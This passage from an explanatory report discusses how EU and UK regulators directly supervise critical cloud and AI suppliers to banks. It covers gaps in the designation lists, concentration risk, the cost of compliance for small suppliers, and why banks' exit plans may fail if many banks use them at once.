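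As CNA reported in December 2026, the EU list contains no company that specialises in AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Google is on both lists and develops the Gemini models, but regulators who oversee a cloud subsidiary may learn little about how its parent trains a model. Marc Andries, who directs the EU's joint oversight, expects AI companies to meet the criteria eventually but gave no date. In the UK, a parliamentary committee recommended in January 2026 that HM Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. The first four designations met only the cloud part of that recommendation.

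Neither list includes CrowdStrike, whose update crashed millions of computers, or Equifax, which sent out wrong credit scores while its service kept running. Equifax's omission points to a gap in these regimes, which mainly address outages. An error like Equifax's would also be unlikely to threaten the whole financial system, so consumer protection agencies and the courts are more likely to deal with it.

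### What a supervisor can do that a bank cannot

A small bank has little chance of inspecting Amazon's data centres or negotiating a better contract. Even a large bank sees only its own dependence on a supplier, while a supervisor with every firm's register of suppliers can see that hundreds of firms rely on the same company. The supervisor may also find that a bank's main supplier and its backup rent computers from the same cloud provider.

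Joint inspection avoids a lot of repeated work. About 19,000 financial firms are subject to DORA, judging by the EU's incident figures. If just 1,000 of them each audited the same cloud provider once a year, the provider would face almost three audits a day, with most of the auditors asking the same questions.

Providers also have too little reason to prevent failures that harm others. After an outage, a cloud company may owe its banking customers a refund, but it owes nothing to a shopkeeper who couldn't take card payments. According to HM Treasury (2024), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee concluded in 2021 that reliance on a few providers could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw those providers more directly. That conclusion was the basis for the UK regime.

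No one yet knows whether direct supervision reduces failures. The EU's first designations were only a year old when the Google and Microsoft outages happened, and the UK's were a few months old.

### Foreign providers, cost and protection for incumbents

Most of the largest cloud companies and AI developers are American. European authorities can inspect and fine them, but they couldn't have overruled the US export order in June 2026. They can at most make banks prepare for such orders.

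A bank can prepare for losing access to a provider by keeping a downloaded open-weight model. Eastern Eye reports that the credit rating agency Moody's suggests open-source models and partnerships with several providers as ways to reduce dependence. A downloaded model keeps working if its developer has an outage or cuts off access, but the bank has to secure and update the model itself.

Supervision also costs providers money, which they can recover by charging banks more. Moody's already worries about "vendor dependence", in which a few dominant AI companies can raise their prices because banks have no alternative.

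The rules could deepen banks' dependence on a few providers if they keep smaller rivals out. Complying with banks' audit and testing demands might cost a supplier €5 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with €10 billion in sales, but 10% for one with €50 million. Small suppliers are spared the expense of direct oversight, which is limited to the largest, but DORA's contract requirements still affect them. Banks may also come to treat designation as an official endorsement. Andries told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining the regime, and this may be part of the reason.

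Supervisors could cause harm themselves by imposing the same bad rule on everyone. Denis Beau of the Bank of France suggested that regulators might eventually set deadlines for installing security fixes, because AI is speeding up the discovery of flaws. If the deadline were too short for a staged rollout, a faulty fix could reach every bank at once.

### Exit plans that can't all work at once

An exit plan sets out how a firm would move to another supplier or bring the work in-house. Its usefulness depends on the available substitutes, and ECB Banking Supervision warned in 2025 that banks had outsourced some critical functions that are "difficult or impossible to replace".

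Even where substitutes exist, they may not have room for everyone. Suppose three cloud companies each serve a third of the banks, and each can take on 20% more work. If one closes, the other two can absorb only 40% of its work. Each bank's plan for switching providers could look sound on its own, but most of the plans would fail if all the closed company's banks used them in the same week.

The shortage of substitutes also weakens the authorities' strongest sanction, which is ordering banks to stop using a provider. If hundreds of banks had to leave quickly, it would cause the kind of disruption that supervision is meant to prevent, so the provider may doubt that the authorities would give the order. An order to phase out one service over two years is a more believable threat.

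An exit plan is little help in a 24-hour outage because moving a bank's systems usually takes far longer. The bank needs a fallback it can use at once. The ECB's advice includes telling customers to hold "sufficient cash" in case an attack affects their bank.

Replacing a scoring algorithm is harder in one respect than replacing a cloud provider. A bank can move its own software to a new cloud and get the same answers, but a different vendor's score will rank some applicants differently. A lender that approves everyone who scores above 690 has to find the cut-off on the new score that carries a similar risk. It can do this by scoring past borrowers whose repayments it already knows, and should do so before it has to switch.

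A firm can bring decisions back in-house only if its staff can still make them. In Meng and Chen's model, people's judgement deteriorates while they rely on AI, so a market that has adopted AI can't easily return to human decisions. That part of the model is theoretical, but a lender could check its own staff's judgement by having them assess a few dozen loans each month without seeing the score.

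Supervisors are better placed than banks to find out whether exit plans conflict. EU authorities already know from the registers which firms use which suppliers. They could ask every customer of one large provider which substitute it would switch to, then compare the total demand with the capacity the substitutes report.
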